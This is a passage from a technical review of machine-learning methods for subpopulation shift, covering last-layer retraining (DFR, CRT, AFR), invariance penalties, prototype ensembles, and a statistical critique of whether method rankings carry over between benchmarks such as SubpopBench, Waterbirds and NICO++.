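
*LISA* blends pairs of examples that share a class but differ in attribute, or share an attribute but differ in class. A blend of a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water keeps the label "waterbird" but has a mixed background, so the background becomes less informative about the class. This weakens the attribute ratio, but LISA needs group labels to find such pairs. With these labels, its worst-group accuracy rises from 77.5% to 88.7% on Waterbirds and from 57.8% to 86.3% on CelebA.

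Invariance penalties act on the features. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) looks for features for which the same last layer is optimal in every domain. The practical version adds a penalty to the loss,

Σ_d ‖∇_w L_d(w · f)‖² at w = 1

where L_d is the loss on domain d, f is the network's output and w is a number that rescales it. The penalty is zero if a slight rescaling would not improve the fit in any domain. *CORAL* penalizes differences between domains in the mean μ and covariance C of the features, for example with ‖μ_d − μ_e‖² + ‖C_d − C_e‖² for domains d and e.

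Both penalties target the attribute ratio, but they can do harm if each attribute value is treated as a domain. In Waterbirds, landbirds make up 98.4% of the images on land and 14.8% of those on water. Features that describe only the bird would have very different means on the two backgrounds, and CORAL would push the network to discard them. IRM has a similar problem, because no single last layer is optimal for both backgrounds. If a bird's core features favour "waterbird" by 4 to 1, its training odds of being a waterbird are about 1 to 16 on land and 23 to 1 on water. Balancing the classes within each domain first would solve both problems.

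Under pure attribute imbalance, every domain has the same mix of classes, so penalizing differences between domains could help the network apply what it learns from common examples to rare ones. The main SubpopBench results do not test this, because the three methods of this kind need group labels in training. Across the settings with group labels, Yang and colleagues report only small improvements under attribute imbalance and almost none under attribute generalization.

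### The case for repairing only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum of features plus a constant. Taking logarithms turns the odds formula into a sum too:

log odds = log(core ratio) + log(attribute ratio) + log(class ratio)

If some features describe the bird and others the background, the last layer can fit the class ratio with its constant term and the attribute ratio with its weights on the background features. Refitting that layer on balanced data would then remove both biases without changing any feature.

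*Classifier re-training* (CRT) re-trains the last layer on training data sampled equally from each class. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) instead uses separate data with equal numbers of examples from each group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced DFR in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fit the new layer ten times on different balanced subsets of the validation data and average the resulting weights. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments.

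Kirichenko et al. argue that ERM learns the core features well but gives the spurious ones too much weight. To test this, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and measured accuracy on ordinary test images and on images of birds on a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
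| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Kirichenko and colleagues found that even the network that never saw a mismatched image recognized birds almost as well as the one trained without backgrounds. They also found that the network's scores for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird and for the background, which supports the additive account.

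*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* tested whether methods such as GroupDRO learn better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO scored 90.6% and ERM 68.8%. After DFR refitted the last layer of each, GroupDRO scored 90.0% and ERM 91.1%. Across six datasets, no group-robust method improved on ERM by more than one or two points after this step. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) reports a similar result on Waterbirds, with 90.2% for ERM features and 88.6% for GroupDRO features.

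However, Waterbirds is weak evidence about what ERM learns, because pretraining supplies most of the features. A ResNet-50 with no earlier training on Waterbirds reached 88.2% after DFR fitted its last layer. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested networks without pretraining, on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was easy to learn but spurious, and the bottom half showed the real class. When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could predict the class almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. When they always matched, this still worked if the bottom half showed other digits or clothes, but not if it showed photographs of cars and trucks. So ERM features can be insufficient when the correlation is total and the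 core feature is much harder to learn.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Balancing the features and the classifier separately

Yang and colleagues tested the argument on all four types of shift. They split each network into a feature extractor and a final classification layer, and trained each part in three ways: with ERM, with balanced sampling, and with weights inversely proportional to group size. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

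| Type of shift | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

They conclude that ERM features are good enough only for certain shifts, and that better features bring notable gains under attribute imbalance.

The gains of 8.1 and 11.9 points are too large to be due to chance, although class imbalance probably contributes to both. The gain of 1.1 points is not good evidence, because random variation in the suite is at least as large. This variation is visible on MultiNLI, where the sizes of the three classes differ by less than half a percent. Methods that balance the classes should therefore do the same as ERM, but ERM scores 66.4%, class resampling 66.8%, class reweighting 64.2% and balanced softmax 63.6%. A spread of 3.2 points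 on one dataset changes an average over two or three datasets by 1.1 to 1.6 points.

It is also unclear whether the experiment balanced the attributes at all. Yang and colleagues' default setting has no attribute labels, so they can only balance by class. If the experiment used this setting, the balanced features under attribute imbalance came from equalizing classes that were already roughly equal, and the experiment would provide little evidence on whether equalizing the attributes helps.

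The six-dataset comparison of ERM and group-robust features is more relevant because it used real group labels on most datasets. It includes MultiNLI and a set of satellite images whose groups are world regions. Its limit of one or two points is compatible with either a small benefit from balanced features or none. The best evidence that features matter under attribute imbalance is still the digit experiment by Alloula and colleagues, where accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply as those digits became rare.

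The attribute generalization figures have a similar weakness, because ImageNetBG and Living17 have nothing to balance. The experiment therefore does not show whether the features or the last layer is at fault.

### Which part fails under attribute generalization?

A pretrained model's features may be adequate for recognizing objects on unfamiliar backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, using ordinary photographs of nine kinds of object. Accuracy was 92% for objects on black backgrounds and 86% for objects on random backgrounds. Refitting the last layer on images with random backgrounds significantly improved both results. ImageNetBG's test set has the same kind of random-background images. In SubpopBench, DFR scored 74.4% on this test set, lower than ERM's 76.8%, probably because DFR's retraining images had ordinary backgrounds.

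*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) makes a similar case for unfamiliar domains. It trains features with ERM on the training domains, then deliberately fits the last layer on the test domain. The results were good enough to suggest that ERM features suffice for many applications if some data from the new domain are available. Under attribute generalization, by definition, no such data are available.

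When some combinations of object and context are missing from the training data, one response is to generate images of them. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) learns separate descriptions of an object and its context, then generates new pairings of the two. On a NICO dataset with 60 classes and six contexts, it matched the best previous image-generation method with a worst-group accuracy of 49.2%, and overall accuracy rose from 85.3% to 85.8%.

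Unseen subclasses pose a different problem, because the network's features must also work for animals that were not in the training data. ERM scores about 20 points higher on Living17 with pretrained weights than without, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in learning good features.

### Why last-layer retraining works

Researchers had reported that refitting the last layer helped even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. If so, refitting would have a benefit beyond that of balancing the data.

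Hill and colleagues first suspected *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge towards their mean. The largest groups would dominate this mean and bias the last layer. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so retraining on them could find a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side.

Their experiments did not support this explanation. The features did not collapse even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and the refitted layer had not reached the boundary with the largest margin after ten times the usual number. The distance from that boundary to a group's nearest correctly classified example also correlated only weakly with accuracy, at about 0.28 on Waterbirds.

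Next, they varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training data and the held-out data. They kept the amount of data constant and let the ERM baseline train on the held-out examples too. Refitting the last layer tended to improve on ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it made results worse when the held-out data were less balanced. A refitted model scored much like an ERM model trained from the start at the same ratio, with correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

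This explains why DFR scores 89.0% on Waterbirds in SubpopBench without group labels and CRT only 76.3%, although both refit the last layer on class-balanced data. CRT uses the training set, where 95% of the birds have the usual background. DFR uses the validation set, where half of each class has the unusual background, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. Much of DFR's lead on Waterbirds therefore comes from refitting on the validation set.

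Other methods balance the groups indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), refits the last layer on held-out data with the same group proportions as the training set. It gives example i a weight proportional to

exp(−γ p_i) / n_y

where p_i is the probability that the ERM model gives to the correct class, n_y is the size of that class and γ is a hyperparameter. Dividing by n_y corrects the class ratio. The exponential gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, many of which belong to rare groups. With γ = 4, an example with p_i = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p_i = 0.9.

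Exactly balancing the groups is not always necessary or best. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* replaced the balanced data in DFR and three related methods with a calculated, unequal mix, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA stayed the same or improved. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

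If last-layer retraining works only by improving balance, it should help little under pure attribute imbalance, where group proportions do not bias the ideal prediction. It also cannot help with an empty group unless the new data contain that group. Results on MultiNLI do not establish whether retraining helps with attribute imbalance, because negation in that dataset is misleading as well as rare. Kirichenko and colleagues gained 8.8 points on MultiNLI with DFR, but in SubpopBench, DFR scores 63.8% with or without group labels for validation.

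### Diverse prototypical ensembles

The *diverse prototypical ensemble* of To and colleagues also starts from fixed ERM features, but replaces the last layer with something more flexible. A *prototype* is a point in feature space that represents a class. A single classifier with one prototype p_y for each class gives

P(y|x) = exp(−D(f(x), p_y)) / Σ_k exp(−D(f(x), p_k))

where f(x) is the feature vector of the input and D is a scaled distance between vectors of unit length. The closer an input is to a prototype, the more probable that class becomes.

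To and colleagues train 15 such classifiers one after another, each on a different random, class-balanced part of the validation data, and average their probabilities. An additional loss grows with the absolute inner products between prototypes of the same class, which pushes them in different directions. They hope some prototypes will represent subgroups that a single boundary would miss, such as waterbirds on land, without requiring subgroup labels.

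The table shows worst-group accuracy without group labels. The baseline is ERM with stronger data augmentation and longer training than in SubpopBench. SC, AI, CI and AG are the types of shift that SubpopBench marks for each dataset.

| Dataset | Types | Strong ERM | With ensemble | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | SC, AI, CI | 77.9% | 94.1% | +16.2 |
| CelebA | SC, CI | 66.5% | 84.6% | +18.1 |
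| MetaShift | SC | 80.0% | 83.6% | +3.6 |
| MultiNLI | AI | 66.5% | 70.9% | +4.4 |
| CivilComments | AI, CI | 69.4% | 68.9% | −0.5 |
| CheXpert | AI, CI | 75.6% | 76.8% | +1.2 |
| ImageNetBG | AG | 86.4% | 88.1% | +1.7 |
| NICO++ | AI, CI, AG | 33.3% | 50.0% | +16.7 |
| Living17 | AG | 53.3% | 63.0% | +9.7 |

Most of the improvement on the first datasets probably comes from retraining on class-balanced validation data. In a separate test on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and CheXpert, increasing the number of prototypes per class from one to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 3.7%, or roughly three points, and using more than 15 added nothing. The average gain over strong ERM on these four datasets is 9.8 points.

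To and colleagues say that their ensemble also has the highest worst-group accuracy under attribute imbalance, and cite CheXpert and CivilComments as examples. Compared with strong ERM, the ensemble gains 1.2 points on CheXpert and loses half a point on CivilComments. It gains a larger 4.4 points on MultiNLI, but AFR does better, at 73.4%. AFR's success suggests that the gains on MultiNLI could come from correcting the misleading link between negation and contradiction. To and colleagues did not test MIMIC-CXR, the cleanest example of attribute imbalance in SubpopBench, so their results do not show an improvement on that type of shift.

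The evidence for attribute generalization is better, except on NICO++. Yang and colleagues removed the rarest pairs of object and context in that dataset from the training set, but kept up to 25 images of each for validation. The ensemble trains on validation data, which includes the groups that are supposed to be new.

Living17 provides a fairer test, because its validation images show the same subclasses as its training images. The gain of 9.7 points is large compared with the standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.7. To and colleagues also trained an ensemble of ordinary linear classifiers of the same size, and the prototypes clearly outperformed it on Living17, ImageNetBG and MultiNLI. More flexible last layers can therefore help with unseen subclasses. However, the result depends on pretrained features, and the pretraining data included the test animals. It shows that prototypes make better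 use of such features, but not whether they would help a network that had never seen those animals. To and colleagues acknowledge having no theory of why diversity helps.

### When a spurious correlation is removable

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study when any method can separate core features from spurious ones. In their model, the training data come from several *environments*, such as hospitals or time periods. The core features have the same distribution and relationship with the label in every environment, but the spurious features' relationship with the label may vary.

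How much it varies matters more than the number of environments. Zhou and colleagues measure the variation by γ, the largest typical difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, given the core features. In a linear model where environments differ only in how the label affects the spurious features, no amount of data can identify the core features if those effects are identical everywhere. If the effects vary enough in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

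k(d − k) / (m γ²)

where d is the number of features, k the number of core dimensions and m the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required. If all landbirds are on land and all waterbirds on water in every environment, γ is zero and no amount of data is enough.

Even when there is enough data to identify the core features, finding them may take too much computation. Under an assumption about how hard a related search problem is, Zhou and colleagues construct cases where an exhaustive search finds the core features from a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. This is a worst-case result, but they expect datasets with a few strong spurious signals, such as Waterbirds and CelebA, to be easier.

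Their experiments on real images test the theory less directly. They compare a strong correlation ("low diversity") with no correlation ("high diversity"). ERM's worst-group accuracy rises from 68% to 84% on Waterbirds and from 76% to 89% on CelebA, as expected when the misleading pattern disappears. IRM's lead over ERM shrinks from six points to two on Waterbirds and from six to one on CelebA. A better test would keep the average correlation constant and vary only how much it differs between environments.

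The theory does not cover attribute imbalance, because a rare attribute unrelated to the class has no spurious relationship to remove. It also does not cover unseen subclasses, because it requires the core features to have the same distribution everywhere, and a puffin, for example, does not have the core features of a duck.

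## Whether method rankings carry over between types

If each type of subpopulation shift harms a classifier differently, the best method for one type may be a poor choice for another, and most of the large comparisons seem to support this. In the SubpopBench results without group labels, ERM averages 59.9% worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, and deep feature reweighting (DFR), the highest-scoring method, averages 66.2%. This lead comes from four datasets whose main problem is a spurious correlation or class imbalance. DFR beats ERM by 34.1 points on CheXpert, 19.9 on Waterbirds, 16.1 on CelebA and 10.7 on CXRMultisite, but averages 0.6 points less than ERM on the other eight datasets. Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern for the methods as a whole, with consistent gains under spurious correlation and class imbalance, little improvement under attribute imbalance and none under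 attribute generalization.

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets, and the best method changed with the shift. CycleGAN, a network that learns to redraw an image with a different attribute value, such as a red square as a blue one, was best under spurious correlation. Pretraining was best under low-data drift and among the best overall under unseen data shift, but not on the two real-world datasets with unseen data shift. Data augmentation and DANN, which trains a network to produce features from which a second network cannot predict the image's domain, were best on the tissue images of Camelyon17. Changing the architecture worked best on the camera-trap photographs of iWildCam. Wiles and colleagues concluded that nobody can pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

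In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues likewise found no method that beat ERM both on datasets with diversity shift and on datasets with correlation shift.

Bell and colleagues compared benchmarks by correlating the published SubpopBench scores for each pair of datasets. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++. Even the scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two most popular tests of spurious correlation, agreed only mildly. Bell and colleagues report similar disagreement within WILDS, but that suite has only four baseline methods, so a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

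### Rank correlations in SubpopBench

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two datasets order the same n methods:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here, d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of six well-known methods without group labels, with their ranks in brackets. Resampling and classifier re-training (CRT) both balance the classes.

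| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% (6) | 41.7% (6) | 27.7% (5) |
| GroupDRO | 73.1% (3) | 74.7% (2) | 31.1% (2.5) |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% (4) | 60.4% (5) | 28.3% (4) |
| Resampling | 70.0% (5) | 74.3% (4) | 31.4% (1) |
| DFR | 89.0% (1) | 75.8% (1) | 26.3% (6) |
| CRT | 76.3% (2) | 74.6% (3) | 31.1% (2.5) |

Four of the six methods change rank by one place between Waterbirds and CheXpert, and the other two keep theirs. The squared rank differences sum to 4, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders of six methods would agree at least this closely. Between Waterbirds and Living17, the sum is 42.5 and ρ is −0.21, or −0.23 after correcting for the tie.

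These figures suggest that a ranking carries over from spurious correlation to class imbalance but not to attribute generalization. But the negative correlation is fragile. It depends largely on DFR, which falls from first place to last, and without DFR it becomes +0.36. Resampling rises from fifth place to first, but the 17 classes of Living17 are equally large, so resampling them amounts to ordinary training with a different random draw. Each class has only 100 test images, so an accuracy of 28% has a standard error of 4.5 points, about twice the standard deviation of all the methods' scores on Living17 (2.3 points).

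The correlation also depends on which methods are included. Between Waterbirds and CheXpert, it is 0.89 for the six methods but 0.33 for all 16 distinct methods with SubpopBench results in this setting. Mixup, for example, ranks second on Waterbirds and 14th on CheXpert. The next table gives ρ over the 16 methods for several pairs of datasets. A value must exceed about 0.50 to be distinguishable from chance.

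| Pair of datasets | Main types of shift | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | Both spurious correlation | 0.27 |
| Waterbirds and MetaShift | Both spurious correlation | 0.04 |
| MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR | Both attribute imbalance | −0.13 |
| MIMICNotes and CheXpert | Both class imbalance | 0.14 |
| NICO++ and Living17 | Both attribute generalization | 0.10 |
| ImageNetBG and Living17 | Both attribute generalization | 0.74 |
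| CelebA and CheXpert | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 0.83 |
| CXRMultisite and CheXpert | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 0.69 |
| Waterbirds and CheXpert | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds and Living17 | Spurious correlation, attribute generalization | 0.08 |

A shared main type of shift is a poor predictor of whether two datasets produce similar method rankings. For five of the six pairs of datasets with the same main type, the rankings agree no more than chance could explain, and the highest correlation in the table is between datasets of different types.

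Method rankings on CelebA and CheXpert are similar because both datasets have very unequal classes. The same nine methods rank in the top nine on both, and all nine give the rare class more weight, whether by resampling, by reweighting or by treating classes as groups. On CelebA, the ninth-place method scores 65.4% and the tenth 60.2%. On CheXpert, the corresponding scores are 68.5% and 60.4%. Within the top nine, ρ between the two datasets is 0.51, below the 0.70 needed for statistical significance with so few methods. So the division between methods that balance the classes and methods that don't carries over, but the finer order may not.

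Method rankings can differ considerably even between datasets with similar class imbalance, as they do between MIMICNotes and CheXpert. One reason is that 14 of the 16 methods score between 80.2% and 84.0% on MIMICNotes, so small differences in score move a method many places.

Method rankings on ImageNetBG and Living17 agree for some other reason, since their classes are equal in size and neither dataset has group labels. Counting ERM and the three methods that tie with it as one method lowers ρ only from 0.74 to 0.73. Resampling and the two versions of CRT do well on both datasets, but they cannot be correcting an imbalance. Details of the training procedure, such as CRT's extra stage, are a more likely explanation.

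### How much of the disagreement is noise?

The reversal between Waterbirds and NICO++ is the most striking evidence that rankings change, but NICO++ is a very noisy dataset. With the planned 50 test images per group, an accuracy of 35% has a standard error of

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 50) = 0.067

or nearly seven points. According to Bell and colleagues, the methods' scores on NICO++ have a standard deviation of 5.8 points. They cite this figure as a sign that the benchmark is not saturated, since it is close to the 6.2 points on Waterbirds. But sampling error alone could produce a spread of that size. Averaging over three training runs does not remove this error, because all three use the same test images.

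The comparison overstates the problem somewhat, since the methods share their test images. If the sampled images from the worst group are unusually hard, they are hard for every method, so the differences between methods change less than the scores do. Suppose two models have about the same accuracy, but on 20% of images one is right and the other is wrong. With 50 test images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about √(0.20/50), or 6.3 points, compared with 9.5 if they had been tested on separate images. In other ways the comparison understates the problem, since some groups have far fewer than 50 images and different methods can have different worst groups.

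Two methods also account for much of the spread in scores. In the results Bell and colleagues analysed for methods that had group labels, DFR scored 23.7% and a reweighted version of CRT scored 23.3%. The scores of the other 17 methods had a standard deviation of only 3.1 points.

The reweighted CRT's low score seems to be due to chance in one small group, since its average accuracy is 85.0%, slightly above ERM's 84.5%. DFR fails more broadly, as its average accuracy is also the lowest of all the methods, at 75.6%. This is probably because balancing the groups leaves too little data to fit a last layer with 60 classes. When DFR has no group labels and balances the classes instead, it scores 38.0% on the worst group, the best result on NICO++ in that setting. The dataset and its shift are the same in both cases, so attribute generalization alone does not explain DFR's poor rank.

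The correlation across all the methods is less dramatic than the one reversal. Bell and colleagues use Pearson's r, which is calculated from the scores themselves and is sensitive to extreme values. Between Waterbirds and NICO++, it is −0.15 for the 19 methods with published results and +0.18 without DFR. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks, is +0.16 with DFR included. None of these values is distinguishable from zero.

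The best methods also changed when Bell and colleagues repeated the experiment, choosing hyperparameters on validation data instead of the test data used for the published results. LISA was now best on Waterbirds. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that a model already classifies well, was now best on NICO++, where it had tied for fourth worst in the published results.

Other differences are far too large to be noise. On Waterbirds, DFR leads the next method by 11.5 points, with a standard error below two points. Balancing the classes raises worst-group accuracy by over 30 points on CheXpert, but by at most a point or two on ImageNetBG. There is therefore strong evidence that gains over ERM depend on the dataset's shift, but weak evidence that the ranking of methods reverses between types of shift.

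### The finding that improvements transfer

Jeon and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that a method that improved accuracy under one shift tended to improve it under the others, even when its designers had intended it for only one. They trained more than 100,000 models to evaluate 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. Three of these pairs are real-world datasets. The other 165 come from five datasets with known attributes, each supplying nine pairs with a single shift and 24 with concurrent shifts.

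Part of the conflict comes from a difference in what was being asked. Wiles and colleagues mostly asked which method is best, whereas Jeon and colleagues asked whether a method still helps under a different type of shift. If one method gains ten points under spurious correlation and five under unseen data shift, and another gains five and ten, the ranking reverses even though both methods help under both shifts. The two studies use the same three basic types of shift and share five datasets and 11 methods or architectures. Both also found that pretraining and data augmentation are widely useful.

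CRT is one method whose benefits transfer in this weaker sense on SubpopBench. It beats ERM on nine of the 12 datasets and is at most 1.7 points behind on the other three. Its average is almost the same as DFR's (66.1% against 66.2%), but it has fewer failures.

More of the conflict comes from the choice of methods. Jeon and colleagues' most successful methods are standard augmentations, which crop, recolour or distort the training images. These raised accuracy even when the training and test distributions were the same, so their benefit is not specific to any shift. The training sets were also very small, ranging from 49 to 1,600 images across the controlled datasets. The CelebA training set with a spurious correlation had 227. With so little data, a technique that reduces overfitting is likely to help under almost any condition. The methods that lead in SubpopBench mostly correct an imbalance,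 so they help little when there is none.

Apart from ERM, only GroupDRO and invariant risk minimization (IRM) appear in both suites, and neither provides much evidence about transfer. When Jeon and colleagues trained networks from scratch, GroupDRO averaged 63.3% on the controlled datasets and the ERM baseline 62.4% (both ±0.8 points), while IRM scored 59.8%. Only four of the study's 12 specialised method variants beat the baseline by more than one point. Because most of them barely help, it is hard to tell whether specialised methods help under shifts they were not designed for.

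The metrics differ as well. Jeon and colleagues measured average accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of every combination of attributes, so a gain on many easy groups can outweigh a loss on the hardest one, which can't happen with worst-group accuracy. The SubpopBench results with group labels include adjusted accuracy, which weights all groups equally, so they allow a rough check of how much the choice of metric matters. The table gives Spearman's correlation between method rankings on Waterbirds and NICO++ under each metric.

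| Metric | All 19 methods | Without DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Adjusted accuracy | 0.27 | 0.49 |

Agreement is higher under adjusted accuracy in both columns, as expected if measuring only the worst group adds noise. This suggests that the metric explains only part of the conflict.

Jeon and colleagues chose hyperparameters on data with the same distribution as the training set, which also favours methods that bring general improvements. Under spurious correlation, only 1% of those examples went against the misleading pattern, so a setting that stops a network from using the shortcut could gain at most about one point of validation accuracy on them and might lose accuracy on the rest. This procedure is unlikely to find the best settings for a method designed to remove shortcuts, whereas the benefit of augmentation can appear on ordinary examples. SubpopBench,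 by contrast, selects by worst-class accuracy when group labels are missing, and some of its validation sets, such as that of Waterbirds, are better balanced than the training data.

Jeon and colleagues say that results on the controlled datasets align with results on real ones, and this is mostly true for pretrained networks. Across the 17 methods that they trained with the same basic network, the rank correlation between average accuracy on the controlled datasets and on iWildCam, Camelyon17 and a satellite dataset is 0.66 for pretrained networks but only 0.20 for networks trained from scratch. The four augmentation methods gain an average of 7.4 points over the baseline on the controlled datasets but lose 2.7 points on the real ones.

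So there is good evidence that some general-purpose techniques help under many shifts. On the controlled datasets, augmentation raises Jeon and colleagues' averages by many times the stated margins of error. Results for single datasets are much less reliable. The study's test set for DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs, has only 80 images, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about five points.

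### Rankings also move within one type

A change in ranking between two types is hard to interpret unless we know how much rankings change within a single type. *Stylized Meta-Album* allows a controlled comparison because every version of its benchmark combines a spurious correlation with class imbalance. The ranking of its seven methods still changes with the number of groups and with μ, the fraction of images that the minority groups keep. ERM trails when there are few groups but catches up when there are 12 classes and 12 styles.

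The strength of the shift alone may explain this. With two classes and two styles, lowering μ from 20% to 5% raises the ratio of dominant to minority images from 5 to 1 to 20 to 1, not counting any difference in class size. Methods that correct the imbalance then have a larger bias to remove. Adding classes and styles reduces that bias, because style becomes a less useful shortcut in training.

Bell and colleagues' Citybirds differs from Waterbirds only in its backgrounds. Both datasets have the same value of K, their measure of how much reweighting the groups helps the worst-performing group. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the four methods with published scores on both datasets.

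| Method | Waterbirds | Citybirds |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | 86.98% (1) | 88.52% (3) |
| Reweighting | 86.68% (2) | 90.50% (1) |
| Resampling | 85.57% (3) | 88.16% (4) |
| GroupDRO | 84.79% (4) | 89.46% (2) |

The rank correlation is exactly zero. These are all strong methods, and including weak ones would probably increase the agreement, but these are the methods a developer would choose between. Their scores on each dataset lie within 2.4 points of one another, so even a near-copy of a benchmark may not reproduce its ranking.

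The choice of label can matter more than the type of shift. Wiles and colleagues tested two unseen data shifts on dSprites, a set of images of simple coloured shapes. When the model had to name the colour of shapes that were missing from training, every method generalized perfectly, so the methods could not be ranked. When the model had to name the shape and the colours were new, the methods performed differently.

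The most useful kind of augmentation also depends on the data. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets of simple rendered objects but harmed performance on Camelyon17, perhaps because the colour of stained tissue carries information about the tumour. The ranking changed again on smaller training sets, where heuristic augmentation did poorly while pretraining and learned augmentation remained useful. A table recommending one method for each type of shift would leave out these differences.

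### Convergent validity

Bell and colleagues propose accepting disagreement between two benchmarks' method rankings only when the benchmarks measure different things. Measurement theorists call agreement between measures of similar things *convergent validity*. Bell and colleagues use K to describe what a benchmark measures. For each benchmark, they plot its agreement with every other benchmark against the difference in K and fit a straight line. The score is the negative of the slope, so a high score means that agreement falls as the difference in K grows.

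Waterbirds and Citybirds score highest, at 0.41, which means that the expected correlation with Waterbirds falls by 0.41 for each additional unit of difference in K. CelebA scores 0.34, CheXpert 0.33, CivilComments 0.30, Colored MNIST 0.24 and MetaShift 0.15. ImageNetBG, MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants score between −0.04 and 0.03, and Bell and colleagues conclude that these last three lack convergent validity.

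It makes sense to expect similar benchmarks to agree, but the slope can be low for another reason. Noise weakens correlations. If R_x and R_y are the shares of the variation in two sets of scores that come from real differences between methods, then, for independent noise,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_x · R_y)

With R_x = 0.9 and R_y = 0.5, even two benchmarks whose true rankings match perfectly would show a correlation of only 0.67. A benchmark where all methods do about equally well has a low R, so it correlates weakly with every other benchmark and its line is nearly flat. ImageNetBG, Animals vs. Plants and MetaShift have the smallest spread of scores between methods, about two to three points, and three of the four lowest slopes. For these datasets, testing convergent validity partly repeats the test of how well a benchmark separates methods. This is not the case for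 MultiNLI, where scores have a spread of 10.9 points.

K also captures only part of how similar two datasets are. CheXpert and Waterbirds have nearly the same K (1.35 and 1.32), while CelebA's is a full unit higher. But in the SubpopBench results without group labels, method rankings on CheXpert agree far more with those on CelebA (ρ = 0.83) than with those on Waterbirds (0.33). Bell and colleagues' results may not follow the same pattern, because they gave every method group labels, which let methods such as GroupDRO and reweighting correct directly for the misleading backgrounds in Waterbirds. Still, a developer without group labels would do better to look at class imbalance than at K.

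### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Based on this idea, Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to calculate K for a new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best there. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. They compared it with two simpler rules: always using the method with the best average over all benchmarks (GroupDRO), or the one with the best average over the valid benchmarks (resampling). One of the eight datasets, Dollar Street, contains photographs of household objects from different regions of the world. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

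| Test dataset | All benchmarks: GroupDRO | Valid benchmarks: resampling | Closest benchmark | Its best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | CheXpert | Class-balanced loss: 87.41% |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | Citybirds | Reweighting: 73.95% |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | Waterbirds | LISA: 88.52% |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | Waterbirds | LISA: 71.09% |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | Colored MNIST | LISA: 72.31% |
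| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | MetaShift | Resampling: 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | Citybirds | Reweighting: 86.68% |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | NICO++ | Focal loss: 59.25% |

Bell and colleagues report that choosing a method based on the closest benchmark gives the best result on five of the eight datasets. On one of the five, NICO++, this rule ties with another that selects the same method. On the other four, it beats the next-best rule by 0.10, 0.19, 0.44 and 1.11 points. The largest lead is on Waterbirds, where the recommendation comes from Citybirds, a copy that they built themselves. Few developers will have a benchmark that similar to their own data.

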